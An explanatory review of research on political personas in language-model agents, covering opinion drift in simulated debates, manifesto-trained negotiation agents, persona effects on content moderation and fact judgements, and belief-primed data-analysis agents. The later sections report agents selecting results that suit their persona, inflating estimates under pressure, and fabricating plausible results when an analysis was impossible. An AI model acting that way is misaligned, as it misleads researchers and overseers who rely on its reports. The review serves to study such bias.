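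Agents also tended to agree more with others who shared their persona. When Gemini 1.5 Pro agents with racial personas tried to persuade each other, they succeeded 46.0% of the time within the same race and 33.7% across all pairings. On science questions, however, the same model's agents agreed slightly less within a race than overall.

If party labels work the same way, a Republican agent would yield more readily to another Republican than to a Democrat, which would help keep the two camps apart. Li and colleagues did not test this. The closest political evidence concerns how agents respond to users. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, models adopted the positions of left-leaning users more readily than those of right-leaning users. The difference remained when the researchers varied the user's politics separately from the position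 the user defended. A left-leaning speaker may therefore have an advantage that does not depend on the argument, which could add to the leftward drift in mixed debates.

### Persona detail, length and opponents

More detail generally makes an agent more partisan, which can reduce drift but can also cause exaggeration. In the X study, adding past posts made agents more partisan than the real users. In Piao and colleagues' experiment, where the problem was drift, the team reminded agents of ten typical reasons for holding their opinion and had them check their own messages. This reduced the average movement by 5–51%, depending on the model and topic.

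However, detail does not always prevent drift. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), agents calibrated on real social-media data still moved towards neutral positions as they interacted. Nudo and colleagues' results likely differ partly because the agents in the X study wrote only single replies, so they had no conversation in which to drift.

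A small calculation shows how the length of an exchange can matter. Suppose an agent starts at +0.7 in a group whose average stays at 0, and that after each round it keeps 90% of its distance from the average. It will be at about 0.41 after five rounds and 0.09 after twenty. Now suppose that the persona stays in the prompt and keeps pulling the agent back, so that a fifth of each new opinion comes from the starting position:

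new opinion = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × (0.9 × old opinion)

This agent settles at 0.5 however long the debate lasts. The second version is a simple case of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard description of how people influence each other. It best fit the behavior of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' discussions among mild personas. So agents do not necessarily keep drifting as a debate gets longer. Taubenfeld and colleagues likewise saw the largest changes in the first round and little movement after nine replies.

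Opponents usually add to the drift, though their effect depends on whether they can change their minds. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) simulated a congressional election with 104 agents, five of which had extreme opinions and instructions never to change them. The average opinion moved 2.8 to 2.9 points towards the extremists on a seven-point scale with GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus, and 0.9 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The five extremists' own answers can account for at most 0.3 points of any of these shifts.

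A few stubborn agents can therefore pull a group towards an extreme, whereas a balanced group of opponents would tend to meet in the middle. The size of the effect is uncertain. Chen and colleagues compared the final opinions in the election with the opening ones, not with those of a group without extremists, so some of the movement might have happened anyway.

### Training agents to hold a party line

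Training might hold an agent to its position when a prompt is too weak to do so. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) tried this in a simulation of the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The researchers trained copies of Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model, on the parties' manifestos.

The training had two stages. Each copy first learned to present its party's promises as its own ("we will" instead of "the party proposes"). It then learned from pairs of answers to the same question to prefer the party's answer over one that was neutral or argued from an opposing ideology. During the talks, each agent could look up relevant passages in its manifesto. Agents for N-VA, CD&V and Open Vld, the three parties that formed the real government, negotiated 22 policy areas over four rounds.

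The team ran the simulation three times and used another language model to trace each provision of the final agreements to its source. On average, 43.7% of provisions came intact from a party's manifesto, 13.7% were weakened versions of manifesto proposals, and 13.7% combined proposals from several parties. Another 22.1% had no basis in either the manifestos or the parties' opening statements. About 46% of the provisions had at least a partial counterpart in the real coalition agreement, but only 10% had a full one.

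These figures show that the agents kept a good deal of party policy through a negotiation. Van Mulders and colleagues did not run the same talks with agents that had only a prompt, so we can't tell how much the training helped. A weakened promise is also hard to interpret, since real parties make concessions in coalition talks. The team did not check whether the second stage of training, which rewarded combative answers, made the agents more partisan than real negotiators.

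One early test suggests that training can overcome a pull towards the centre. In simulated coalition talks, a mediator drafted the agreement, and it favoured the moderate parties when the researchers used an untrained model. They replaced it with the copy trained for N-VA, the largest party, and told it to act as a neutral broker. N-VA then had the most influence in all three simulations, with 40% of the total. That is less than its 50% share of the coalition's seats, but some of that influence may come from having its own model draft the agreement.

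## Does a persona change judgements of fact and harm?

Companies use language models to judge text as well as to write it, for instance to decide whether a post is hateful or a headline is true. Researchers can check these judgements against the facts or against the labels that human raters have already given many posts, whereas a political questionnaire has no right answers. They can therefore tell whether a persona makes a model's judgements worse or only different, although people also disagree about what counts as hateful.

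### Extreme personas as moderators

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, had six open-weight models take the Political Compass Test as each of the 200,000 PersonaHub personas. For each model, they picked 400 extreme personas, 100 from each quarter of the compass. They ranked personas by distance from the centre (60% of the score) and closeness to the quarter's diagonal (40%), so personas that were extreme on only one axis ranked lower.

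Each persona's politics came from the model's own test answers, not from a label. Some descriptions were openly political, such as a socialist who argues against free trade, but one of the left-libertarian personas was just a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball. Explicit party labels might well have had larger effects.

Each model then took on each of its 400 personas and judged the same material. Three text models (Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion) judged 10,000 posts, and three models that also accept images judged 458 memes. The prompt told the model to reflect the persona's likely "values, biases, worldview and sensitivity level to hateful content" but didn't specify them, so the model had to supply them.

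Overall accuracy hardly changed for most models. Averaged over the personas, adding a persona made the text models 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points more accurate and two of the image models 0.4 and 1.1 points less accurate. Civelli and colleagues describe all the changes as negligible, but the smaller Qwen image model's accuracy fell from 63.8% to 57.3%, and with a persona it caught fewer than one in ten of the hateful memes.

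The personas changed the kinds of error more than the accuracy. The larger Llama was 78.9% accurate with authoritarian-right personas and 77.9% accurate with left-libertarian ones, but it caught 73.8% of the hateful posts with the authoritarian-right personas and 83.5% with the left-libertarian ones. The published rates imply that, over 10,000 posts, an average authoritarian-right persona missed about 570 hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 1,540 harmless ones, while an average left-libertarian persona missed about 360 and wrongly flagged about 1,850.

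Left-libertarian personas flagged the largest share of posts or memes in five of the six models. The left-right divide alone doesn't explain this, because in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen text model, left-authoritarian personas flagged the smallest share, 28.2%, compared with 32.5% for left-libertarian personas.

Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* that politics also divides personas more than most other traits do. They had three newer models label 500 posts as normal, offensive or hateful under 21 personas, each defined by one trait, such as age, religion or political view. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among Mistral Medium's political personas was 0.57, compared with at least 0.83 among its personas within every other category. The gap was much smaller in GPT-OSS-120B, and in Qwen3-32B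 education divided the personas just as much as politics did.

All three models tended to rate posts as more severe than the human raters had, with or without a persona. In Mistral Medium and GPT-OSS, the right-wing persona came much closer to the human labels than the left-wing one, probably because it flagged fewer posts, which offset the models' general strictness. A persona can therefore improve a model's accuracy by cancelling out an existing error, without making the model judge more carefully.

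### Equal accuracy with opposite errors

Suppose a platform tests a progressive persona and a conservative persona on 100 posts. Forty are hateful, and half of these attack the left and half the right. The other 60 are harmless criticism, split equally between the two sides. In this invented example, the personas make the following errors:

| Error | Progressive persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
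| Misses a hateful attack on the left | 0 | 10 |
| Misses a hateful attack on the right | 10 | 0 |
| Flags harmless criticism of the left | 10 | 0 |
| Flags harmless criticism of the right | 0 | 10 |
| Total errors | 20 | 20 |

Both personas are 80% accurate, and both miss ten hateful posts and wrongly flag ten harmless ones. The difference appears only when the platform counts errors by target. Under the progressive persona, hateful attacks on the right stay up while fair criticism of the left is removed. Under the conservative persona, the opposite happens.

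### Attacks on the persona's own side

Civelli and colleagues tested for this kind of bias with 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. The dataset labels them all as hateful, so a perfect moderator would flag every one. This time they chose personas by economic score alone, 200 from the far left and 200 from the far right. The table shows the share of attacks on Democrats and on Republicans that the text models flagged.

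| Model | Attacks on Democrats: left personas | Attacks on Democrats: right personas | Attacks on Republicans: left personas | Attacks on Republicans: right personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8% | 41.5% | 51.2% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.8% | 44.4% | 45.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.9% | 49.0% | 55.5% | 68.0% |

In the small Llama, left-wing personas flagged more posts whichever party the posts attacked. In the two larger models, left-wing personas flagged more attacks on Democrats and right-wing personas flagged more attacks on Republicans. The same was true of the other five target groups, which included communists, liberals and conservatives.

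The team also measured how often personas agreed with each other, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two personas agree on 90% of posts and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. In the table, "same group" means the same quarter of the compass for general posts and the same economic side for political attacks.

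| Model | General posts: same group | General posts: different groups | Political attacks: same group | Political attacks: different groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

On general posts, personas agreed almost as much across groups as within them. On political attacks, agreement fell both within and across groups, and it fell most between opposing groups. The gap between groups was wider in the larger Llama model than in the smaller one, which suggests that more capable models separate the two sides more sharply, though this comparison covers only one pair of models.

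Since every political post was hateful, the test can't show whether right-wing personas would also flag fair criticism of Republicans, as the conservative persona does in the invented example. It also gives no figure for the models without a persona, so it is unclear whether the left-wing or right-wing personas moved further from the default.

Even so, the result weakens the doubt Song and colleagues raised about whether questionnaire answers predict a model's behaviour elsewhere. Personas with opposite economic scores on the Political Compass Test also judged posts differently, so the scores predict some behaviour outside the test, at least for extreme personas.

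### True headlines and inconvenient evidence

Judging hate speech is partly a matter of opinion, so a stricter test is whether a persona makes a model worse at judging facts. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) gave eight models eight personas, covering four political and socio-demographic attributes. Motivated reasoning is reasoning towards a conclusion you want to reach, such as one that suits your party. The study used two tasks taken from experiments on people.

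In one task, the models had to tell true headlines from misinformation. Personas reduced their ability to do so by up to 9% compared with the same models without one.

The other task required the models to interpret numerical evidence from a scientific study. Such questions are tricky because raw counts can mislead. Suppose crime fell in 200 cities that banned carrying handguns and rose in 50, while among cities without a ban it fell in 90 and rose in 10. The 200 makes the ban look successful, but crime fell in 80% of the cities with a ban and 90% of those without one. A reader who wants the ban to have worked may stop at the 200, while a reader who doesn't has a reason to work out the percentages.

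On gun control, models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to interpret the evidence correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. This increase is relative, so if a model were right 40% of the time when the answer conflicted with its persona's politics, it could be right 76% of the time when the answer suited them. The 90% figure is a maximum, but even half that effect would matter to anyone using such a model to read research.

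Dash and colleagues also tried prompts meant to reduce the bias, but they were largely ineffective. One possible reason is that the model then has conflicting instructions, to think like a partisan and to be impartial.

A model can produce this "motivated" pattern without wanting a particular conclusion. Its training text contains many partisans who misread evidence, so a model that imitates a partisan well may imitate the mistakes too. Whether a mistake comes from something like a motive or from imitation doesn't matter to the person relying on the answer, but it does affect how one might fix it, since a model that is only imitating should recover when the operator removes the persona.

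### Motivated reasoning without a persona

In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models without an assigned persona behave like motivated partisans. They repeated four experiments from 2013–2016, originally run with 8,558 people, on ten models from five companies.

The experiments changed the information or instructions people received and measured their support for a policy. In one, people read about an energy law, sometimes with a note about which parties supported it. Some expected to have to justify their party affiliation later, and this made them side with their party more. Others had to justify their opinion of the law, and this made no difference. If models reasoned the same way, the conditions that raised or lowered people's support should have done the same in models.

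The models mostly did not reproduce the human results. Pate and colleagues compared the conditions using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. No model had a strong positive correlation with the human results in any of the four experiments. GPT-4o mini did best in the energy experiment, at 0.53, but scored −0.26 in another on oil drilling and immigration. The data are also incomplete, because seven of the ten models declined to answer too often in at least one experiment.

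This does not necessarily contradict Dash and colleagues' findings. They changed the model's assigned identity, while Pate and colleagues' main experiments gave the model no identity and changed the surrounding cues. A reminder of party loyalty is unlikely to affect a model with no assigned party, so a model could ignore such cues and still produce biased answers once it has a persona.

In a further check, Pate and colleagues gave some of the models personas with ten traits, including party and ideology, and repeated an experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes. The personas changed the answers, but all the correlations with the human results stayed below 0.24, and none was statistically significant.

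This check was a weak test of partisan bias, however. It averaged over personas from both parties, so opposite biases could have cancelled out. The models had also supported both technologies in almost every condition of the original run, which left little variation to explain. Together, the two studies suggest that a persona can align a model's judgement with a political side, but they don't show that the model responds to persuasion and party cues as people do. The evidence therefore supports the term "human-like" in Dash and colleagues' title better for the models' errors than for the process that produces them.

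### Partisan messages and news sources

A persona can also affect which messages a model endorses. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) asked six small models how likely they were to endorse a text, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely). The prompt described the model as a typical, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. The texts were 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine and 3,532 passages from news articles. Half of each set used one of four persuasion techniques: slogans, name-calling, loaded language, or appeals to fear or prejudice.

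| Text | Typical user | Left-leaning user | Right-leaning user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets without a technique | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.43 |
| Tweets with a technique | 2.10 | 2.41 | 3.43 |
| News without a technique | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.39 |
| News with a technique | 3.05 | 3.04 | 3.55 |

The left-leaning and right-leaning personas gave nearly the same scores on plain tweets but differed by a full point on tweets with a persuasion technique, because the technique lowered the scores of every persona except the right-leaning one. The same pattern was weaker in the news passages, where some of the largest increases for the right-leaning persona were on topics such as border security and immigration arrests.

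The models may have learned a stereotype that right-wing users like inflammatory language. Alternatively, the right-leaning persona may have been responding to the content, if more of the inflammatory texts happened to favour right-wing positions. The analysis can't distinguish these explanations because it compared different texts with and without a technique, and did not separate the rhetoric from the political side each text took. Comparing versions of the same message with and without the loaded words would distinguish them. No real users rated the texts, so the results also don't show whether the personas exaggerate a real difference.

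A model may also have to judge sources, for instance when it helps a search engine choose which news sites to rely on. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (2023), all the models rated the credibility of American news sources with a liberal bias by default. When given partisan roles, they consistently favoured sources that matched the role's politics. An agent with a persona could therefore summarise every article fairly and still give a slanted answer, because its selection of articles was slanted.

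### How much should a persona matter?

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) analysed ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. They found that the annotators' own traits explained less than 10% of the variation in the ratings. This widely cited finding, which Civelli and colleagues mention among the limits of persona prompting, seems to conflict with the evidence above, but it describes human annotators rather than models.

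The annotators' traits explained at most 10.6% of the variation in any dataset, while differences between the texts explained up to about 70%. Most datasets recorded only basic demographics, but the traits explained little even in the three that also recorded attitudes (3.6%, 4.5% and 10.6%). For comparison, similar traits explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

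Hu and Collier also tested six large models by giving them an annotator's traits and asking them to predict that person's ratings. Adding the traits reduced the average error by 0.05 to 0.22 points on the three datasets with five-point ratings, but GPT-4, the best model overall, became slightly less accurate on all three. Personas helped more on survey questions where people's traits predicted their answers well. On those questions, the best model captured 81% of the variation that a simple statistical model could explain.

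This suggests that a persona should have little effect on most judgements and a large effect on the few that closely follow party lines. That fits Civelli and colleagues' results for the larger Llama, where the gap between same-group and cross-group agreement was about 0.04 on general posts and 0.17 on political attacks. Debevc and colleagues also found that personas had modest effects on judgements of general hate speech compared with model size and the group under attack. An average over mostly non-political posts will therefore understate a persona's effect on judgements of the political ones.

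Small effects can also add up. The larger Llama flagged 36.7% of posts when given a left-libertarian persona and 31.5% when given an authoritarian-right one, a difference that would amount to 52,000 posts in every million.

Hu and Collier's result also gives a reason to suspect that models with personas exaggerate the differences between people. If real people's traits barely predict how they rate most texts, a model's ratings should not change much with the persona. Hu and Collier considered the Llama 2 models arguably too sensitive to persona information. It is still unknown whether models also exaggerate differences in how people judge political attacks, because Civelli and colleagues did not ask real left-wing and right-wing people to label the posts.

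## What happens when a persona-driven agent analyses data?

A data analyst makes dozens of decisions before reaching a single result, while a content moderator makes one per post. To test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, for example, an analyst has to decide how to measure immigration, which countries and years to include, which differences between people to adjust for, and what kind of statistical model to fit. Several options are usually reasonable, and they can lead to different answers. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. A persona could influence every one of these decisions, and the final report would show only the options the agent chose.

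In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested this by giving agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs.

### One hundred analyses and one report

The agents ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the immigration question, they used data from the International Social Survey Programme, in which about 152,000 people in 46 countries were asked whether governments should provide things like jobs, health care and housing.

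One system prompt described a scientist who felt strongly that immigration laws should be much tougher and believed that immigration generally undermines support for redistribution. The other described a scientist who wanted the laws relaxed and believed that immigration does not undermine support for social programmes and may even increase it. Both prompts told the agent to analyse the data rigorously, and neither asked for a particular result.

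Each agent worked for ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten statistical models, recorded the results and used them to plan the next round. At the end it chose one of its 100 analyses as its main finding. Every analysis estimated how much the probability of supporting government welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The team ran 20 agents per persona, and each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

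Miao and colleagues describe this as priming with beliefs alone, but the prompts did slightly more than describe the agent's politics. They instructed the agent to approach empirical analysis "from this perspective" and to trust its own judgement about which findings were credible, and every round began with a reminder to recall its perspective. These instructions fall well short of telling the agent to cheat.

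The team repeated the experiment with three other questions: whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether a ratio of gut bacteria affects body weight. Opposing personas reached different conclusions on all three, so the effect does not depend on political content.

### What the gaps measure

For a one-point rise in immigration, the pro-immigration agents' average estimate of the change in welfare support was 0.020 (2 percentage points) higher than the anti-immigration agents'. Among 42 teams of human researchers who had analysed the same survey, the gap was 0.028. Miao and colleagues conclude that the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap.

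The Z statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The gap in Z among agents was 5.7, which is wide enough to have a clearly significant negative result at one end and a clearly significant positive one at the other. The gap among human teams was only 0.6, which rarely changes whether a result is significant.

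The agents' gap was smaller than the human gap in effect size but about nine times as large in Z, so their standard errors must have been much smaller. An estimate of 0.010 has a Z of 1 if its standard error is 0.010, but a Z of 5 if it is 0.002. One likely reason is that each agent had to pick one headline result from 100, and a precise result looks more convincing, whereas the typical human team submitted about a dozen models, including weak ones. Crude statistical mistakes are a less likely reason, because another agent checked each final report and corrected its standard errors where necessary.

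Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real relation between immigration and welfare attitudes. The opposing personas still differed by 0.008. Unbiased analysts would have found small effects in both directions regardless of persona, so this gap must come from the agents' choices.

The agents' choices account for the whole gap of 0.020 in the original experiment, not just 0.008 of it, because all the agents had the same data there too. Real data probably allow a wider gap because they contain real differences between countries and periods, which one analysis can turn into a positive effect and another into a negative one.

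The main figures compare the two personas with each other, not with an agent that has no stated belief, so they don't show which persona moved the agents further from their default.

### A disputed human benchmark

The human figures come from an experiment reanalysed in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026). The experiment's 158 researchers, in 71 teams, stated their views on immigration policy and then produced 1,253 models of the same survey data. Borjas and Breznau found that pro-immigration teams estimated more positive effects than anti-immigration teams. The difference was 0.033 in the raw averages and 0.085 after adjusting for the researchers' disciplines and experience. The agents' gap of 0.020 would be 61% of the raw difference and 24% of the adjusted one, so the 72% depends heavily on the choice of human comparison.

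It is also unclear whether the gap Miao and colleagues report between human teams is ideological. According to their methods section, they classified teams by whether the team believed that immigration reduces welfare support, and called the believers anti-immigration. Borjas and Breznau report in the *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (2026) that this belief was almost uncorrelated with attitudes to immigration (−0.08) and had no significant effect on the estimates. A comparison based on belief might still be reasonable, since the agents' personas stated a belief about the evidence as well as a policy view, but it would not measure political bias.

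The human effect may not exist. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) argue in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* that it depends on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 results from four teams. They found no significant effect in 81 of 84 alternative models, according to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* (2026). Borjas and Breznau deny that there was an error and stand by their conclusions in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026).

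None of this affects the gap between the agents, which comes from a controlled experiment, but it means nobody can yet say with confidence whether agents exaggerate or understate the ideological bias of human researchers.

### Exploration and selection

The human experiment recorded only the results that teams submitted. The agents logged all their work, so Miao and colleagues could see where the gap arose.

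In the first round, the opposing personas produced nearly identical average results on all four questions. The gap then widened as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, which the team calls exploration. The analyses that agents finally reported were even further apart than their tenth-round averages because of selection, the agents' tendency to choose results that suited their persona. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

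The agents' notes show how agents can get similar results and then take the analysis in different directions. Two agents ran a simple regression that pooled all countries, and both found a small negative association between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent recorded the effect as "consistently negative". The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and decided to compare each country only with itself over time.

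The pro-immigration agent's objection is reasonable, since countries with many immigrants differ from others in all sorts of ways. But the bias lies in when the agent raised it. An agent that looks for problems only after an unwelcome result will discard more unwelcome results than welcome ones, even if every objection is sound.

Across the agents' analyses, comparing each country only with itself made a positive result somewhat less likely. How the agents measured immigration mattered much more. They could use the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) or the flow (net migration over a period). Using flows raised the odds of a positive result about fivefold, while using stocks cut them to about a ninth. The pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using flows.

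More generally, each persona favoured the choices that tended to support its belief (a correlation of 0.72). A gap remained when the researchers told every agent to use the same immigration measure and welfare score, so the choice of measures can't fully explain it. A gap also appeared when they replaced Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4.

### Reviewers passed reports from both sides

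An agent that bends its analysis towards a belief may still pass review. Miao and colleagues had Codex review a summary of each final analysis and decide whether it contained a methodological error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. Of the 160 reports, 137 (86%) passed. Pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing personas on any question, and the main results include only reports that passed.

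Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. The reviewers did not know that agents had written the analyses. In 31 of the 40 cases (78%), at least two of the three reviewers passed the analysis.

These rates suggest that most of the reports were defensible individually, but the test was lenient because reviewers were told not to count a different reasonable choice of measure or sample as a mistake. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 70% of the analyses, but two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of analyses at random would also agree about 70% of the time. The AI review may therefore be a poor guide to which analyses an expert would reject. Neither the AI nor the human reviewers saw the other 99 analyses, where any evidence of selection would be.

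### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

A p-value doesn't reveal selection either. It is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the reported one if there were no real effect, assuming the analyst would have used the same method on any data. If the analyst tried 100 methods and reported the best, that assumption is false.

Miao and colleagues propose a companion measure, the m-value, where m stands for multiverse. It keeps the data fixed and asks how unusual the reported result is among the results of other plausible analyses. For a reported result t:

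m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share of analyses with a result ≥ t)

The doubling follows the usual convention for p-values and allows for extreme results in either direction.

Suppose there are 200 plausible analyses of a survey. One team reports a Z of 3.1, with a p-value of about 0.002. Only four of the 200 analyses have a Z that high, so the smaller share is 4/200, or 0.02, and m is twice that, or 0.04. A second team reports a Z of −2.2, with a p-value of about 0.03. Fifty of the 200 analyses have a Z that low, so m is 2 × 0.25, or 0.5. The first team's result looks stronger by its p-value, but it depends on an unusual choice of analysis, while the second team's result is typical of the 200 analyses.

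Nobody has a complete list of plausible analyses, so the team estimates the m-value with a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap:

1. A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one.
2. Several agents with each persona analyse the data and log every analysis, including those they don't report.
3. A separate agent reviews the analyses and removes any with major errors.
4. The remaining analyses form the comparison set, and the formula above gives the m-value of any reported result.

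For the immigration question, 60 agents produced about 6,000 analyses at a cost of about $100, and 4,392 passed the checks. About 71% of those showed a negative effect. The middle 95% had Z statistics from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative result or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of effect sizes spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval, which is the uncertainty researchers normally report for a single analysis.

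### Why the human results suggest selection

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the 42 human teams. If the teams had picked analyses at random from the comparison set, their m-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 5% (45 analyses) below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. Instead, 13.5% (roughly 121 analyses) were below 0.05 and 1.8% were below 0.01.

People would produce this kind of excess if they reported the most striking of several results. The excess was larger among statistically significant results, 40% of which had an m-value below 0.05. Significant results tend to be more extreme anyway, so they should be compared with the agents' own significant analyses, of which only 16.7% were as extreme.

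However, the argument depends on people and agents choosing from the same set of analyses. About 20% of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never used. A team trained in such a method could get results at the edge of the distribution without selecting among analyses. The 897 analyses also come from only 42 teams, so one team with an unusual approach could contribute dozens of extreme values. Miao and colleagues' significance tests treat each analysis as separate evidence, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

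Two thirds of the agents that built the comparison set, however, had a partisan persona and searched for results that suited it. This probably added more extreme results to the set, which would have the opposite effect and make extreme human results look less unusual. The excess is consistent with selective reporting, but it does not show how much selection took place.

### Who decides which analyses are plausible?

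An m-value depends on the comparison set, which the researchers had to design. They named seven kinds of choice for the agents to vary, such as the sample and the control variables. They gave equal weight to the pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral personas, and left the final decision on each analysis to a language model. With more pro-immigration agents, the set would probably contain more positive results, and a positive human result would look more ordinary.

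Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value is meaningful only relative to a declared set. When they rebuilt the set with Codex, the human analyses kept nearly the same ranking (a correlation of 0.93), and 93% stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. This shows that the choice of model matters little, but not that different personas, instructions or review standards would give the same answer.

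One of their examples suggests that the standards were loose. A human team reported that a one-point rise in immigration cuts support for welfare by 35 percentage points, with a Z of −12.2. This is hard to believe, yet its m-value was 0.03 rather than close to zero. The formula implies that about 1.5% of the comparison set, or around 65 approved analyses, had a Z at least as low.

In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) criticise fixed lists of choices like the one these agents followed, because such lists can miss choices that matter. Their system instead extracts the choices from the code agents have written. A person still has to judge which choices are acceptable, but the system makes that judgement easier to inspect.

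A low m-value is a reason to ask why a team chose its method, but it doesn't make the result wrong. Most analysts may share the same mistake, and Borjas and Breznau point out that an unconventional analysis can come closer to the truth.

*Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes a way to measure selection directly. The method reruns an agent on parts of the data and estimates how readily the agent picks an analysis because the result looks good. This can work only if the analyst can be rerun, so it would not help with the human teams.

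### An experiment in which belief mattered less

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran a similar experiment a few months earlier in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* and found that belief alone had only a modest effect. They ran 4,946 analyses with four Claude and Qwen models. The agents tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that match their ideology more closely.

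Each agent had one of five personas. One was neutral, one expected the hypothesis to be false, and one expected it to be true. The prompts for the other two told the agent to search exhaustively for the analysis most favourable to the hypothesis, and the stronger prompt added in capital letters that this was the agent's main goal and that the method did not matter.

Agents with the strongest confirmation-seeking persona declared the hypothesis supported more often than agents with the sceptical one, by 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset. The difference was much smaller between agents that merely expected the hypothesis to be true and those that expected it to be false. In two of the three datasets, these agents' p-values were almost indistinguishable from those of neutral agents.

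Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor passed 67% of the runs. The failure rate was 53–57% for the two confirmation-seeking personas and 21–23% for the others, so auditing reduced the effect of the instructions but did not remove it. The auditor read the full record of each run, including the code and its output, while Miao and colleagues' reviewer saw only a summary of the final analysis, so the lower overall pass rate doesn't mean that Bertran and colleagues' agents did worse work.

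The two studies therefore seem to disagree about whether belief alone is enough to slant an analysis. Several differences between them could explain this:

- **The quantity to estimate.** Bertran and colleagues told every agent exactly what to estimate, which removes some freedom. But a gap persisted when Miao and colleagues did the same, so this is at most part of the answer.
- **The outcome.** A yes-or-no verdict can hide a moderate shift in an estimate. That would not explain why the p-values were so similar.
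- **The length of the search.** Miao and colleagues required ten rounds and 100 analyses, while Bertran and colleagues let agents decide how much to explore.
- **The wording.** Miao and colleagues' prompts reminded the agent of its perspective in every round. Bertran and colleagues' believing persona came with a reminder to stick to sound analytical practices and be transparent about the strength of the evidence.

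The length of the search seems the most convincing explanation, because Miao and colleagues' personas hardly differed in the first round. The repeated reminders may also have driven the gap, and neither study can separate the two explanations. Running Miao and colleagues' ten rounds without the reminders would separate them.

Explicit requests also had a large effect in other work. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) describes an experiment by other researchers in which two coding agents, given different framings and put under increasing pressure, analysed four political science datasets that contained little or no real effect. According to Miao and colleagues, framing alone shifted the results modestly in such work, while explicit prompting could make agents inflate their estimates.

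Real users will often fall between these extremes, for instance by mentioning the result they expect. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested prompts of this kind on Claude Code and Codex, which had to reproduce published results. Overall accuracy stayed stable for Claude Code and rose from 62.1% to 74.1% for Codex. But when an analysis was impossible, both agents dropped their correct judgement that it was and made up plausible results using numbers from the published paper. Average accuracy can thus improve while an agent becomes less honest about missing evidence.

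Bertran and colleagues conclude that researchers should publish their exact prompts along with their code and data.

### Agents with no persona

An agent without a persona can still have beliefs about a question. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) tested whether such beliefs affect an agent's analysis by giving four agents identical made-up data under different descriptions, over 1,800 runs in total. The agents used medical data to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer, with the exposure described as Covid-19 vaccination, alcohol or an unnamed "exposure X". They looked for fraud in election data labelled as coming from the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country. They also forecast whether an attacker would win a war, with either China attacking Taiwan, Turkey attacking Cyprus, or one unnamed state attacking another.

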